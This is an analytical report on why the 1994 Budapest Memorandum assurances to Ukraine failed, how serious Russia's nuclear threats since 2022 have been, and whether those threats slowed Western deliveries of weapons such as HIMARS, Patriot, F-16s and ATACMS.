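The United States and the European Union, which then included Britain, imposed sanctions on Russia. Blinken said in Berlin that the aim was to persuade Russia to end its aggression, not to weaken it or topple Putin. He reported that a record $151 billion in capital had left Russia in a year and that the rouble was at an all-time low, though he attributed both to falling oil prices and economic mismanagement as well as the sanctions. He acknowledged that the fighting in Ukraine continued. The sanctions may have discouraged Russia from advancing further, but they did not make it give up Crimea.

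Ukraine also received military help, most of it non-lethal. By March 2015 the United States had committed more than $120 million in security assistance, including protective vests, night-vision goggles, bomb-disposal robots and radars that locate enemy artillery. British soldiers began training Ukrainian troops that year.

Ukraine wanted more aid. At a U.S. House hearing in early 2015, one participant said the first deputy speaker of Ukraine's parliament had told him the country urgently needed anti-tank weapons such as the Javelin, an American shoulder-fired missile. A week earlier, Secretary of State John Kerry had told the same committee that President Barack Obama was still undecided about lethal aid.

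Obama's officials disagreed about whether to arm Ukraine, and Blinken seems to have changed his mind. In November 2014, he thought that "defensive lethal equipment" might make Russia think twice, according to The Moscow Times' *Top Official Says U.S. Should Consider Giving Ukraine Lethal Aid*. Four months later, he warned that Russia would probably match any military support and then double, triple and quadruple it, which could start "an escalatory cycle that is hard to control" (Donahue and Lynch, 2015, *Obama Administration Increasingly Divided Over Arms to Ukraine*). Other top advisers were pressing Obama to send arms.

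In the same Berlin speech, Blinken described the United States, Britain and Russia as "guarantors" who in 1994 had given Ukraine the guarantees it wanted, and he accused Russia of tearing up that commitment. American diplomats had avoided the word "guarantee" at the time. Blinken used it to condemn Russia, while still advising against sending Ukraine weapons.

Obama told Jeffrey Goldberg of *The Atlantic* in 2016 that Ukraine would be vulnerable to Russian military domination "no matter what" the United States did, and that Americans had to be clear about "what we are willing to go to war for", as quoted in RFE/RL's *Obama* (2016). In Goldberg's summary, which Democracy Digest reprinted, Ukraine was a core interest for Russia but not for the United States, so Russia would always have "escalatory dominance" there, meaning that it would be willing and able to respond to any US escalation by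 escalating further.

*The Obama Doctrine and Ukraine*, a 2016 Brookings commentary, objects that the United States could have done more to help Ukraine resist without going to war with Russia. The objection is fair, because Obama tended to treat fighting for Ukraine and arming it as a single decision. The United States could refuse to fight and still sell Ukraine missiles. Russia might have responded by sending more tanks, but it would have had to pay for them and explain more dead soldiers at home.

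Donald Trump's administration did sell the missiles. It promised Ukraine defensive weapons in December 2017 (DW, 2018, *US approves sale of anti-tank missiles to Ukraine*) and notified Congress of the sale on 1 March 2018. The Federal Register notice (2018) lists 210 Javelins and 37 launch units for up to $47 million. *US State Department Approves Javelin Missile Sale To Ukraine* (Dahlgren, 2019) reports a second sale, of 150 missiles, in October 2019.

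The front in Donbas hardly moved after these sales, so the cycle of escalation Blinken had feared did not happen. But these sales were less likely to provoke escalation than a sale in early 2015 would have been, because the heaviest fighting was over by 2018 and a few hundred missiles could not threaten Russia's hold on Donbas. In the autumn of 2021, as American officials became convinced that a bigger war was coming, the United States "quietly sent a lot of weapons to Ukraine", Blinken later said in an interview quoted in The Standard's *Blinken admits US sent arms to Ukraine ahead of conflict*.

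### Did Putin ready his nuclear forces over Crimea?

In the March 2015 documentary, an interviewer also asked Putin whether Russia could have put its nuclear forces on alert during the Crimea operation. "We were ready to do it," he replied, as quoted in DW's *Putin* (2015). Retellings have often exaggerated this answer. Putin said he had been willing to order an alert, but he did not say that he had ordered one.

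Putin said he had been unsure whether the West would intervene militarily, so he had prepared for "the worst possible turn of events", according to RFE/RL's *Putin Was 'Ready For Nuclear Alert'* (2015). He had told foreign leaders who telephoned him that Crimea was historically Russian and that Russia could not abandon the people there. He thought this openness was why nobody had been "in the mood to start a world war".

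Putin said this a year later in a state television film celebrating the annexation, so he had reason to make the operation sound daring. If he kept his readiness to himself in 2014, it cannot have influenced what Western governments did that spring, though they did know that Russia had thousands of nuclear warheads. The remark is better evidence of Putin's own thinking. He says he took the risk of Western intervention seriously and was prepared to meet it with a nuclear signal, of the kind he sent in 2022.

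### The last appeal

On 19 February 2022, with Russian troops massed around Ukraine, Zelenskyy told the Munich Security Conference that Ukraine had tried three times since 2014 to convene consultations under the memorandum, without success, and would now try a fourth and last time. He evidently did not count the Paris meeting as a success, since Russia had not attended. He said that if consultations failed again, Ukraine would have every right to believe that the memorandum was not working and that the whole bargain of 1994 was in doubt.

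The four signatories did not meet. Two days after the speech, Russia recognised the separatist territories in Donbas as independent states, and on 24 February it invaded. Russia broke the same promises on borders and force as in 2014, but on a far larger scale. The United States and Britain responded with sanctions and weapons but did not send troops to fight.

They also took the matter to the UN Security Council, where on 25 February Russia vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion. Paragraph 4 required this step only if the aggression or threat involved nuclear weapons, and Putin did not order the nuclear alert until two days after the veto. Williams and colleagues note that he blamed Western sanctions and what he called aggressive statements by NATO officials. It is therefore debatable whether the order was a threat against Ukraine under paragraph 4. Even if it was, Russia could have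 vetoed a second resolution.

### Why the assurances failed

Neither Britain nor the United States had a duty to fight for Ukraine. Ukraine's leaders knew in 1994 how little the assurances would be worth in a crisis, as Budjeryn wrote in *The Budapest Memorandum*, an article published while Russia was taking Crimea. But the lack of a duty cannot be the whole explanation, since the United States led the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 although no treaty obliged it to. The memorandum also cannot explain why American policy changed, because its text was the same when Obama sent vests, when Trump sold Javelins and when Biden sent far more after the invasion.

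Russia's role as a signatory explains more of the failure. The memorandum's two remedies, consultation and the Security Council, both depended on Russia's cooperation. Russia could veto Council action against it, whereas Iraq had no veto when the Council authorised the use of force to free Kuwait. Yet the United States could have armed Ukraine without Russia's consent in 2014, but it chose not to send lethal weapons.

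Judging by the public record, that choice had more to do with low stakes for the United States than with nuclear fear. Obama said fairly openly that Ukraine mattered less to the United States than to Russia. When he and Blinken spoke of Russia's ability to escalate, they meant conventional military power and arms supplies, in which Russia, as Ukraine's neighbor, would have had the advantage even without nuclear weapons. They may still have worried about nuclear war in private.

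The comparison with 2022 also suggests that fear of Russia's nuclear weapons was not the main obstacle to arming Ukraine in 2014. Russia made much louder nuclear threats in 2022, yet Ukraine received many more weapons. Ukraine's patrons now saw more at stake for themselves. Three days into the invasion, Liz Truss, then British foreign secretary, said that if Putin was not stopped in Ukraine, the Baltic states, Poland and Moldova would be under threat. Ukraine's army was also stronger than in 2014 and better able to use the weapons it received.

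The stakes rose sharply in 2022, yet the patrons still would not send troops, which suggests that something besides indifference held them back. Truss also warned of a possible conflict between Russia and NATO and said, "We do not want to go there." Fear of war with a nuclear-armed state is the most likely reason, though the prospect of a large conventional war would have been frightening enough. In 2014, by contrast, low stakes alone could explain the inaction of governments that would not even send anti-tank missiles, let alone soldiers.

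Those stakes were partly the result of earlier neglect. Budjeryn writes that the memorandum was supposed to be the basis for closer cooperation, and that under Clinton Ukraine became the third-largest recipient of American aid. Then corrupt businessmen took control of much of the Ukrainian state, and Western governments grew tired of the country. By 2014 Ukraine was weak, and few people in Washington or London had much at stake there.

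A legally binding version of the Budapest Memorandum would probably have changed nothing. Russia also broke its friendship treaty with Ukraine, even though both countries had ratified it by 1998, as Budjeryn points out.

A binding promise to supply weapons might have made more difference. Because Obama's advisers were divided in early 2015, such a promise could have brought Ukraine Javelins about three years sooner. It would not have saved Crimea, which Russian troops controlled before the ministers met in Paris. Only a promise to fight might have kept Russia out, provided Putin believed it. The United States had refused to make that promise in 1994.

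## What nuclear threats has Russia made since 2022, and how serious were they?

Russian officials have talked about nuclear war throughout the invasion of Ukraine, but Western governments seem to have found evidence that Russia might actually use a nuclear weapon only once, in the autumn of 2022. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, comes to this view by separating what leaders say from what their forces do. George Perkovich, who studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, divides frightening signals into four kinds:

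- An allusion is a reminder that a state has nuclear weapons and could do terrible damage with them.
- An expressed threat is an official statement, backed by some physical act, that the state may soon use them unless its adversary meets a demand.
- A gesture is a physical act, such as an exercise, that the state wants others to notice.
- A preparation is a step towards firing a weapon. Soldiers might take warheads out of storage, mount them on missiles and hide the missiles near their launch points.

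Perkovich takes a verbal threat more seriously if it comes from the leader who can order a launch, contains a clear demand, and is made while the state is suffering losses that meet its own criteria for nuclear use. He takes an act more seriously if it is rare, secret, hard to detect, and involves the warheads themselves. An exercise that Russia films for television is therefore less alarming than unannounced activity at a warhead storage site.

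### From the invasion speech to the summer of 2022

In *For as Long as It Works* (2025), Tõnis Idarand, a former Estonian diplomat, dates the first signal to September 2021, when Zapad-2021, a large Russian exercise, culminated in a simulated nuclear strike on NATO. Idarand also points out that Russia moved its yearly strategic nuclear exercise from the autumn to 19 February 2022, five days before the invasion. Many cameras filmed the February exercise, and Perkovich thinks Putin meant the pictures mainly for Europeans.

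On 24 February 2022 Putin warned anyone who stood in Russia's way of consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history". He did not specify them, but after Russia's recent nuclear exercise most listeners must have understood this as a nuclear threat. The French foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, replied that NATO was a nuclear alliance too.

The alert order of 27 February had a small physical effect. Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, reported the next day that he had increased staffing at the command posts of the strategic nuclear forces. American officials said they did not fully understand the order and had seen no "muscle movements" in those forces, according to *The Long Shadow*, a 2024 brief by Williams and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Some experts suspected that Russia had also made its command network more ready to transmit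 a launch order, but nobody confirmed this. Idarand thinks the order lacked credibility as a threat because Putin presented it as a response to sanctions and hostile remarks.

The United States tried to ease tensions by postponing, and later cancelling, a test flight of an intercontinental missile. Russia still tested its new Sarmat missile in April. In March, France sent two extra nuclear-armed submarines to sea, so that three of its four were out at once. President Macron did not announce this, but according to Perkovich he intended Russia to detect it.

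Russian officials often combined a threat with a denial. On 28 March the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia would use nuclear weapons only if the existence of the state was threatened. He then referred to Putin's warning to outsiders on the day of the invasion and said he thought everyone understood what Putin had meant. By May the foreign ministry was dismissing reports of Russian nuclear threats as lies. Idarand suspects that some of these contradictions were deliberate, because they kept Western governments uncertain.

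### The autumn of 2022

In August 2022, Russia made reassuring statements about nuclear weapons. During a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Putin declared that nobody could win a nuclear war. Shoigu said Russia had no military need for nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The conference failed because Russia alone blocked its final document. In September, Ukrainian troops broke through in the Kharkiv region.

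On 21 September 2022, Putin said Russia would use every weapon it had if its territorial integrity was threatened, and added, "This is not a bluff." Russia was about to annex four Ukrainian regions that it only partly controlled. A few days later, Lavrov said all of Russia's laws and doctrines would apply to any land added to its constitution, which would include these regions. Ramzan Kadyrov, the leader of Russia's Chechen Republic, called for the use of low-yield nuclear weapons.

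Perkovich reports that American intelligence agencies, drawing partly on intercepted Russian military communications, secretly told Biden there was up to a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons against Ukrainian targets if its lines failed dramatically and its control of Crimea was in doubt. That estimate applied only if such a collapse happened. If the chance of a collapse had been, for illustration, one in five, the chance of a collapse followed by nuclear use would have been at most one in ten.

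CSIS cites a *New York Times* report that Russian military leaders, without Putin, discussed in October when they might use a nuclear weapon. CIA director Bill Burns later said there had been a "genuine risk" of Russia using tactical weapons, as quoted in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, a Columbia University article.

On 23 October Shoigu began calling Western defence ministers to say that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Gerasimov made similar calls, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations wrote to the secretary-general, and the defence ministry said it was preparing to operate in a radioactive environment. Russian officials had made similar claims since the start of the invasion, but this time they said the danger was imminent and repeated the story in unison while Russia held a large nuclear exercise. Western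 governments feared that Russia was inventing a pretext for nuclear use, or planned to set off a device itself and blame Ukraine. The International Atomic Energy Agency investigated and refuted the claim, according to *Nuclear risk during the Russo-Ukrainian war (2022–present)*, an encyclopaedia entry.

American officials had been warning Russia in private for weeks. In September the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said they had told the Kremlin at very high levels that any nuclear use would have "catastrophic consequences for Russia". The United States, Britain and France reportedly threatened to respond with conventional weapons. David Petraeus, a retired American general who no longer spoke for the government, publicly described one possible version, in which the United States would destroy the invading forces and sink Russia's Black Sea Fleet (Statement's *Are Europeans Facing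 the Breaking of the Nuclear Taboo*). Idarand writes that American officials also used direct contacts to have Russia confirm that its published conditions for nuclear use still applied.

India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told Shoigu on 26 October that using nuclear weapons "goes against the basic tenets of humanity". The same day, Putin repeated the dirty-bomb accusation but said Russia had "no need" to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. A Russian diplomat repeated the accusation on 27 October, and then the campaign stopped. On 2 November Russia's foreign ministry reaffirmed that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war. On 4 November Xi Jinping told the visiting German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, that the world should oppose the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them. In mid-November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, China and India, called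 both the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them "inadmissible".

CSIS thinks Western, Indian and Chinese pressure all contributed to the softer tone but does not rank them. Xi's statement cannot have ended the dirty-bomb campaign, which was already over. The timing of Singh's call means it could have helped end the campaign, but Russia may have dropped the story because few outsiders believed it. India's displeasure seems to have lasted. According to the Arms Control Association's *Putin Denies Wielding Nuclear Threats*, Bloomberg reported in December that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had declined his annual meeting with Putin because of the nuclear threats.

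### How close did Russia come?

Some specialists thought at the time that people were overestimating the danger. The German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP 2022) called it "mistaken" to believe that Moscow was making extensive and reckless nuclear threats. In its view, Russia had carefully calibrated its rhetoric to keep foreign armies out, discourage aid and pressure Kyiv. The institute did not rule out nuclear use, especially if the war endangered the survival of Putin's regime. The British historian Lawrence Freedman also considered the risk low, believing Putin was saving nuclear weapons for a threat to the state's existence.

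The public evidence mostly supports them. No government has publicly reported that Russia moved warheads to launchers for use in Ukraine. Officers in any nuclear-armed state discuss when they might use their weapons, and Putin was apparently not part of the October conversations. Russia's doctrine at the time allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened "the very existence" of the state. Losing Kherson, a city Russia had captured that spring, did not come close to meeting that condition.

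The evidence for serious danger is largely secret. Perkovich has heard only vague hints that the intelligence showed Russia might be readying tactical weapons, so outsiders cannot check the basis for his judgment that this was the war's one serious nuclear threat. Officials who were cautious about arming Ukraine also have an interest in describing the danger as grave. But they gave their private warnings before they knew how the crisis would end, which suggests they believed them.

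The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a high chance of nuclear use after a Russian collapse is compatible with a low chance overall. The collapse never came, so the American estimate was never tested. In November Russia withdrew its troops from Kherson across the Dnipro river in reasonable order, and nobody seriously threatened its hold on Crimea. Putin may therefore never have had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That is also a problem for the claim in *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons*, a personal newsletter essay, that he backed down because he believed Biden would carry out his threats.

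### Weapons for Belarus

Once the front had stabilised, Russian threats became less urgent, and Putin turned to changes in policy. On 21 February 2023 he suspended Russia's participation in New START. On 25 March he announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, its ally north of Ukraine, and argued that the United States had long kept nuclear bombs in allied countries. The Belarusian president, Aleksandr Lukashenko, had removed his country's non-nuclear status from its constitution a year earlier.

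Moscow and Minsk both claim that Russian nuclear weapons have arrived in Belarus, and Russia formally keeps control of them, according to Ukrainian Prism's *Putin and Lukashenko’s Nuclear Blackmail*. If the claim is true, this is the largest known movement of Russian warheads connected with the war. But it added little to the danger to Ukraine, which Russia could already strike from its own territory. Western governments criticised the decision to deploy the weapons but reacted with restraint.

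Russian officials also linked some conventional weapons to nuclear arms. In March Putin said Russia would regard British depleted-uranium shells as having a nuclear component. These shells use depleted uranium because its density helps them pierce armour, and they cannot cause a nuclear explosion. In July Lavrov said Russia would treat F-16 fighters in Ukraine as a nuclear threat because some NATO versions can carry nuclear bombs.

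By October 2023, some Russian hard-liners wanted to set off a nuclear explosion in Ukraine, elsewhere in Europe or in a test over Siberia to restore the West's fear of Russia. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Putin did not join them and seemed to enjoy appearing as the calm decision-maker.

### The drills, the doctrine and the Oreshnik

On 6 May 2024 Putin ordered tactical nuclear forces to practise deploying their weapons. Idarand describes the exercise as routine, although Moscow presented it as a response to Western escalation.

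Putin announced changes to the nuclear doctrine that September, while Washington was still considering whether to permit strikes, and signed the new version on 19 November. The 2020 version had listed four situations in which Russia might use nuclear weapons: a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, an attack on them with weapons of mass destruction, an attack on the systems that control Russia's nuclear forces, and conventional aggression that threatened the state's existence. The 2024 version lowered the threshold for conventional aggression to a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also added a situation in which Russia has reliable information that aircraft, cruise missiles or drones are crossing its border in a massive attack.

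Another new clause directly concerns Ukraine's situation. If a non-nuclear state attacks Russia with the participation or support of a nuclear-armed state, Russia will regard this as a joint attack by both. The 2024 clause resembles the exception in paragraph 5 of the Budapest Memorandum, which only limited Ukraine's protection, but it also makes the nuclear-armed state a possible target.

A joint attack would still have to meet one of the conditions for nuclear use, so the clause is not a promise of nuclear retaliation. It also does not define "support", which could mean anything from satellite pictures to missiles, so a government deciding whether to send a weapon cannot tell from the text whether Russia would consider it an attacker. Putin can also ignore the doctrine, either by using nuclear weapons when its conditions are not met or by holding back when they are. The revision is therefore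 better evidence of what he wanted Western leaders to worry about than of what he would do.

Two days after the signing, Russia fired an Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile was not carrying a nuclear warhead. *Documentation Nuclear Escalation Dynamics*, Horovitz and Smetana's coding rules for a large dataset of nuclear signals, counts the first use of such a missile as a nuclear signal. It does not count routine launches of the shorter-range Iskander, which can also carry a nuclear warhead, because Western governments no longer associate them with nuclear escalation.

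The Oreshnik could also lose its force as a threat if Russia keeps using it. By May 2026 Russia had fired a third one, at the Kyiv region, according to *Russia's Oreshnik and the grammar of escalation* (2026), a commentary on a personal website. The commentary still treats the launch as a deliberate message that Russia has weapons Ukraine's air defences cannot stop.

### The signals of 2025 and 2026

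Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, made new nuclear threats in the summer of 2025. He cannot order a nuclear launch, but Statement reports that the United States responded by moving two nuclear submarines. Moving forces was an unusual response to verbal threats.

In the autumn, Russian commentators discussed resuming nuclear tests. Mikhail Khodarenok, a retired colonel, argued that Russia would only need to drill a shaft, lower in a small device and detonate it (Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Transitions to Nuclear Intimidation*). Putin was more conciliatory, proposing that Russia and the United States keep to New START's limits after the treaty expired.

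In February 2026 Russia's foreign intelligence service revived the dirty-bomb allegation, this time claiming that Britain and France were considering giving Ukraine components and technology for such a device and that Germany had refused to take part. *Vladimir Putin Issues Nuclear Warning as Russia Alleges Western 'Dirty Bomb' Plans*, an article on the partisan Russian site Pravda.ru, offers no evidence beyond the agency's statement and notes that Western governments have not confirmed the claim. Putin told security officials that Ukraine used every means against Russia except nuclear ones and probably understood how using those could end.

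Reports in August that Putin might launch a nuclear strike stem from a Bloomberg article of 26 August. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian officials believe Putin could launch nuclear strike on Ukraine, media reports*, people close to the Kremlin told Bloomberg that more Russian officials now believed Putin could at some point consider using tactical nuclear weapons as a last resort. This account of officials' views is second-hand, and Bloomberg found no sign of preparations. Alexander Gabuev, director of the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center in Berlin, called the risk extremely low, arguing that Russia could still escalate with conventional missiles and that tactical nuclear weapons are of limited use against dispersed troops.

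In the autumn some of the threats concerned NATO territory. On 1 October Putin said Russia would consider using all its weapons if anyone directly attacked its territory, including Kaliningrad, a Russian region between Poland and Lithuania (Irtafax's *кремль знову заговорив про ядерну зброю після заяви Кушнера*). The same day he called the moment dangerous and said nobody must ever use weapons of mass destruction (The Moscow Times' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment*, 2026). The day before, NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, had said he did not consider a nuclear strike on the Baltic states a real risk.

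On 23 November Medvedev published an article in a Russian law journal arguing that the doctrine effectively permits a "preventive" nuclear strike if the state's existence is in danger or Russia faces unacceptable damage, such as from a massive conventional air attack (Ta Nea's *Προειδοποίηση Μεντβέντεφ* (2026)). He claimed that Russia's opponents had already created situations in which it considered using nuclear weapons, but said there had been no "direct necessity" to do so and that the decision was Putin's (Indian Defense News' *Russian Leader Medvedev Warns of Possible Nuclear Strike* (2026)). The Institute for the Study of War regards the article as part of an information campaign to make the West stop Ukrainian strikes inside Russia, not as a sign that Russia is preparing to use nuclear weapons (OBOZ.UA's *"Сигнал" для Заходу*).

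In an interview published two days later, Kushner said Putin had assured the American negotiators that he did not intend to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. Irtafax notes that Kushner cited no published document. The assurance is easy to withdraw, but it came from Putin, who can order a launch, whereas the threat came from Medvedev.

OBOZ.UA reports that Western intelligence services suspect Russia could put a satellite with a nuclear warhead into orbit as early as December 2026. Nobody had confirmed this by the start of the month.

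### Counting the signals

Three widely circulated counts of Russia's nuclear signals measure different things. The CSIS dataset covers both Russia and the West, as does a December 2025 working paper from SWP and a Czech institute, summarised in Peace Research Center Prague's *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war*. *Putin claims Russia is not engaged in nuclear saber-rattling*, a fact-check by the American state-funded broadcaster Voice of America (VOA), covers only statements by top Russian officials. The monthly rates below are each count divided by the number of months it covers.

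| Dataset | What it counts | Period | Entries | Entries per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Russian and Western words and acts | First 18 months of the invasion | Nearly 450 | About 25 |
| SWP and Prague | Russian and Western words and acts | Autumn 2021 to January 2025 | 452 | About 11 |
| VOA | Russian statements | February 2022 to December 2024 | 135 | About 4 |

The CSIS and Prague paper totals are nearly the same only by coincidence, because the Prague paper covers a period more than twice as long. The Prague paper lists what its researchers considered relevant and does not claim to be exhaustive. Both totals include Western entries, so neither is a count of Russian threats.

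The Prague coders put each signal into one of eight categories for Russia or one of eight for the West. They also rate its intensity from 1 (least escalatory) to 8 (most escalatory), adding a minus sign to Russian scores.

| | Russia | The West |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restating existing doctrine | Restating NATO's promise to defend its members |
| 2 | Setting new conditions for nuclear use | Threatening a response to nuclear use |
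| 3 | Acts such as exercises and missile tests | Acts such as exercises and missile tests |
| 4 | Hinting at future changes in nuclear policy | Hinting at steps Russia may see as escalation |
| 5 | Formally changing nuclear policy | Formally taking such steps, such as sending new long-range weapons |
| 6 | Warning that escalation could get out of control | Assessing Russia's nuclear posture |
| 7 | Blaming the West for Russia's nuclear moves | Shaming Russia and defending the norm against nuclear use |
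| 8 | Lowering tension | Lowering tension |

Most Russian signals fall into category 6. The economist Thomas Schelling called this kind of pressure a "threat that leaves something to chance." A leader warns of a danger that nobody fully controls, without promising to use nuclear weapons. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) uses Schelling's idea to explain how Putin tried to deter NATO support by keeping Biden uncertain. Such a warning is hard to disprove, and Putin does not look weak when nothing happens.

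Analysts can also disagree about how to classify a single statement. Horovitz and Smetana use Putin's invasion speech as an example of category 2 because he attached new consequences to outside interference. Perkovich treats the signals of February 2022 as allusions accompanied by a gesture. VOA counts Putin's March 2024 remark that "weapons exist to be used" as a threat, but he was referring to a danger to the state's existence or harm to its sovereignty, and much of that condition was already in Russia's published doctrine.

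CSIS found that Russian officials intensified their nuclear signals when their army was losing, which fits the peak in October 2022. But Putin ordered the nuclear alert in February 2022, when he probably still expected a quick victory, and revised the nuclear doctrine in 2024, while his troops were advancing. Both times he was reacting at least partly to what the West was doing or might do next.

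The number of threats is a poor guide to the danger. VOA attributes five nuclear threats to Putin in 2022, nine in 2023 and thirteen in 2024, but 2022 is the only one of those years in which American intelligence is known to have told the president that Russia might really use a nuclear weapon.

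## Did the threats slow and limit Western arms deliveries?

Ukraine eventually received most of the weapons it asked its Western backers for, but it often waited a year or more, and for over two years the United States did not let it fire American weapons into Russia. Fear of escalation explains the limits on targets better than it explains the delays, which can have many other causes. Forbidding Ukraine to fire a missile it already has into Russia saves neither money nor training time, so fear is the most likely motive for the ban.

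Roy Allison, who studies Russian foreign policy at Oxford, writes in *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine* (2025) that Russian intimidation had "some success in constraining western military aid". He reviewed speeches, statements, communiqués and interviews by leaders and officials in Russia, Ukraine, the United States and its main NATO allies from February 2022 to January 2025. He sorted the Western patrons' restraints into four kinds, taken from the Cold War scholar Alexander George: limits on the weapons, the targets, the people taking part and the area of fighting. Allison had no records of how governments reached their decisions so, as he acknowledges, he cannot prove that a given threat caused a given refusal. His sources are good evidence of what officials said they feared, and comparing weapons and governments helps test whether they meant it.

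American officials considered more than Russia's reaction when deciding which weapons to send. In June 2023 a senior State Department official told *The Washington Post* that the administration asked four questions about each weapon: whether Ukraine needed it, whether Ukrainians could use it, whether the United States had it to give, and how Russia would respond. The article, which The Day reprinted as *Biden shows growing appetite to cross Putin's red lines*, also reports that Pentagon officials denied that fear of escalation affected their own calculations. The Pentagon was reputed to be more cautious than the White House or the State Department, but it also had to find the stocks and train the crews, so its caution may have come from those tasks rather than from fear of Russia.

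Gustav Gressel, a military analyst at the European Council on Foreign Relations, sees strong indications that Russia also made nuclear threats in closed talks to stop deliveries of long-range weapons, combat aircraft and certain armoured vehicles. But Gressel (2024), in *Fear and Laughter at Russia's Attempts at Nuclear Blackmail in Ukraine*, allows that Western politicians may have imagined some of the Russian red lines. If they did, part of their caution came from knowing that Russia had nuclear weapons rather than from any particular threat.

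### Eight weapons and how long Ukraine waited for them

Reports often say only that Ukraine asked for a weapon early in the invasion. For those weapons, the table below counts the wait from 24 February 2022, which may overstate it slightly.

| Weapon | First request | First refusal | Approval | First delivery or use | Days from request to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIMARS, American rocket launchers | Start of the invasion | 30 May 2022, for rockets able to reach Russia | 31 May 2022, with shorter-range rockets | June 2022 | About 95 |
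| Patriot, American air defence | Early 2022 | First weeks of the war | December 2022 | In use by May 2023 | About 300 |
| Western-built tanks | 2022 | 2022, mainly German hesitation | January 2023 | 2023, with American Abrams tanks last | Up to 340 |
| F-16, American fighter jets | Soon after the invasion | January 2023 | May 2023 | First jets confirmed on 31 July 2024 | About 450 |
| Storm Shadow, British-French cruise missiles | Undated | None on record | May 2023 | May 2023 | Unknown |
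| ATACMS, American ballistic missiles | Early in the war | 2022 | By October 2023 | October 2023; longer-range version on 17 April 2024 | About 600 |
| Taurus, German cruise missiles | May 2023 | 2023 | None by October 2026 | Not delivered | More than 1,200 without approval |
| Tomahawk, American cruise missiles | By October 2025 | October 2025 | None reported | Not delivered | No approval |

The patrons also attached conditions to some weapons, and gave different reasons for holding them back.

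| Weapon | Limits on range or targets | Main reasons for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| HIMARS | No firing into Russia until May 2024 | Rockets might reach Russia |
| Patriot | None comparable | American trainers would have to enter Ukraine; later training, maintenance and cost |
| Western-built tanks | Fairly small numbers | German fear of escalation |
| F-16 | Long delay after approval | The jets could carry long-range missiles |
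| Storm Shadow | No deep strikes on undisputed Russian territory until November 2024 | Britain did not hold the missile back |
| ATACMS | First version limited to 165 km; no use in Russia until November 2024 | Possible strikes deep inside Russia |
| Taurus | Withheld altogether | Germany might be drawn into the war; since 2026, Ukraine no longer needs it |
| Tomahawk | Withheld altogether | Escalation and damage to diplomacy |

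Many of the dates come from a September 2024 list by Max Hunder of Reuters. Sources disagree on when the United States changed its position on F-16s. Allison gives June 2023, but The Day's article gives May, and POGO's *The Bunker* (2023), a newsletter from a Washington watchdog group, dates the change to Biden's trip to Japan that month.

Ukraine asked for most of these weapons at about the same time, so the waits mainly reflect the order in which its patrons agreed to send them. They generally agreed later to weapons that could reach farther into Russia, with ATACMS near the end. The exception is Storm Shadow, a long-range missile that Britain sent about five months before the United States sent its first ATACMS.

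HIMARS launchers can fire both ATACMS and shorter-range rockets, so Ukrainian crews could have used either with little extra training. The United States sent only the shorter-range rockets at first. A *New York Times* article reproduced by George Washington University reports that officials ruled out ATACMS for fear that Ukraine would hit targets deep inside Russia. The United States also had fewer ATACMS to spare, so this fear may not have been the only reason. But small stocks cannot explain why the first ATACMS it sent were a short-range version.

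### Training, cost, stocks and politics

Ukraine wanted Patriots to shoot down missiles over its own cities, yet it waited about 300 days for them. According to The Washington Times (2023), officials argued privately in the first weeks of the war that American troops would have to enter Ukraine to train crews, which was out of the question. This objection reflected fear of a direct clash with Russia, though not of a Ukrainian strike on Russia. Later in 2022, officials instead cited training, maintenance and the system's billion-dollar price. They approved a Patriot battery in December after repeated Russian attacks on power stations and other civilian infrastructure. The system was no cheaper or simpler by then, but the United States had become more willing to deal with obstacles that had never been insurmountable.

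Once Ukraine had Patriots, scarcity became the bigger problem. In July 2025 the Pentagon suspended some deliveries to review American reserves, as Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported, and Trump said within days that deliveries, mainly of defensive weapons, would resume. CSIS's *Trump Sends Weapons to Ukraine* argues that the pause mostly moved American orders ahead of Ukrainian ones at the factories, which could delay Ukraine's equipment by years. In 2026 the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov gave 2027 to 2029 as the delivery date for some Patriot missiles, according to Kyiv Post's *EXPLAINED*. Scarcity is enough to explain such delays without Russian threats.

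Ukraine waited about 450 days for Washington to agree to F-16s, then almost as long again for the first aircraft. Allison connects American caution to the jets' ability to carry long-range cruise missiles. Hunder reports that pilots began training only in August 2023, after lengthy negotiations over which countries would provide jets or training. Fear of Russia may have slowed those negotiations, but any air force would need a long time to retrain its pilots and ground crews. If Biden had agreed in the summer of 2022, Ukraine might have had the jets in 2023.

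Fear of long-range strikes does not explain Germany's hesitation to send tanks, which cannot hit anything far inside Russia. Eastern European countries had sent Soviet-designed tanks from the start, but Germany worried that Russia would see Western-built ones as escalation. Allison finds that Russia's public threats were less about tanks than about long-range missiles, so the German government was more cautious than those threats warranted. It may have been responding to the private threats that Gressel describes. The history of the Second World War also gave Germans reason to hesitate before sending tanks to fight Russians again.

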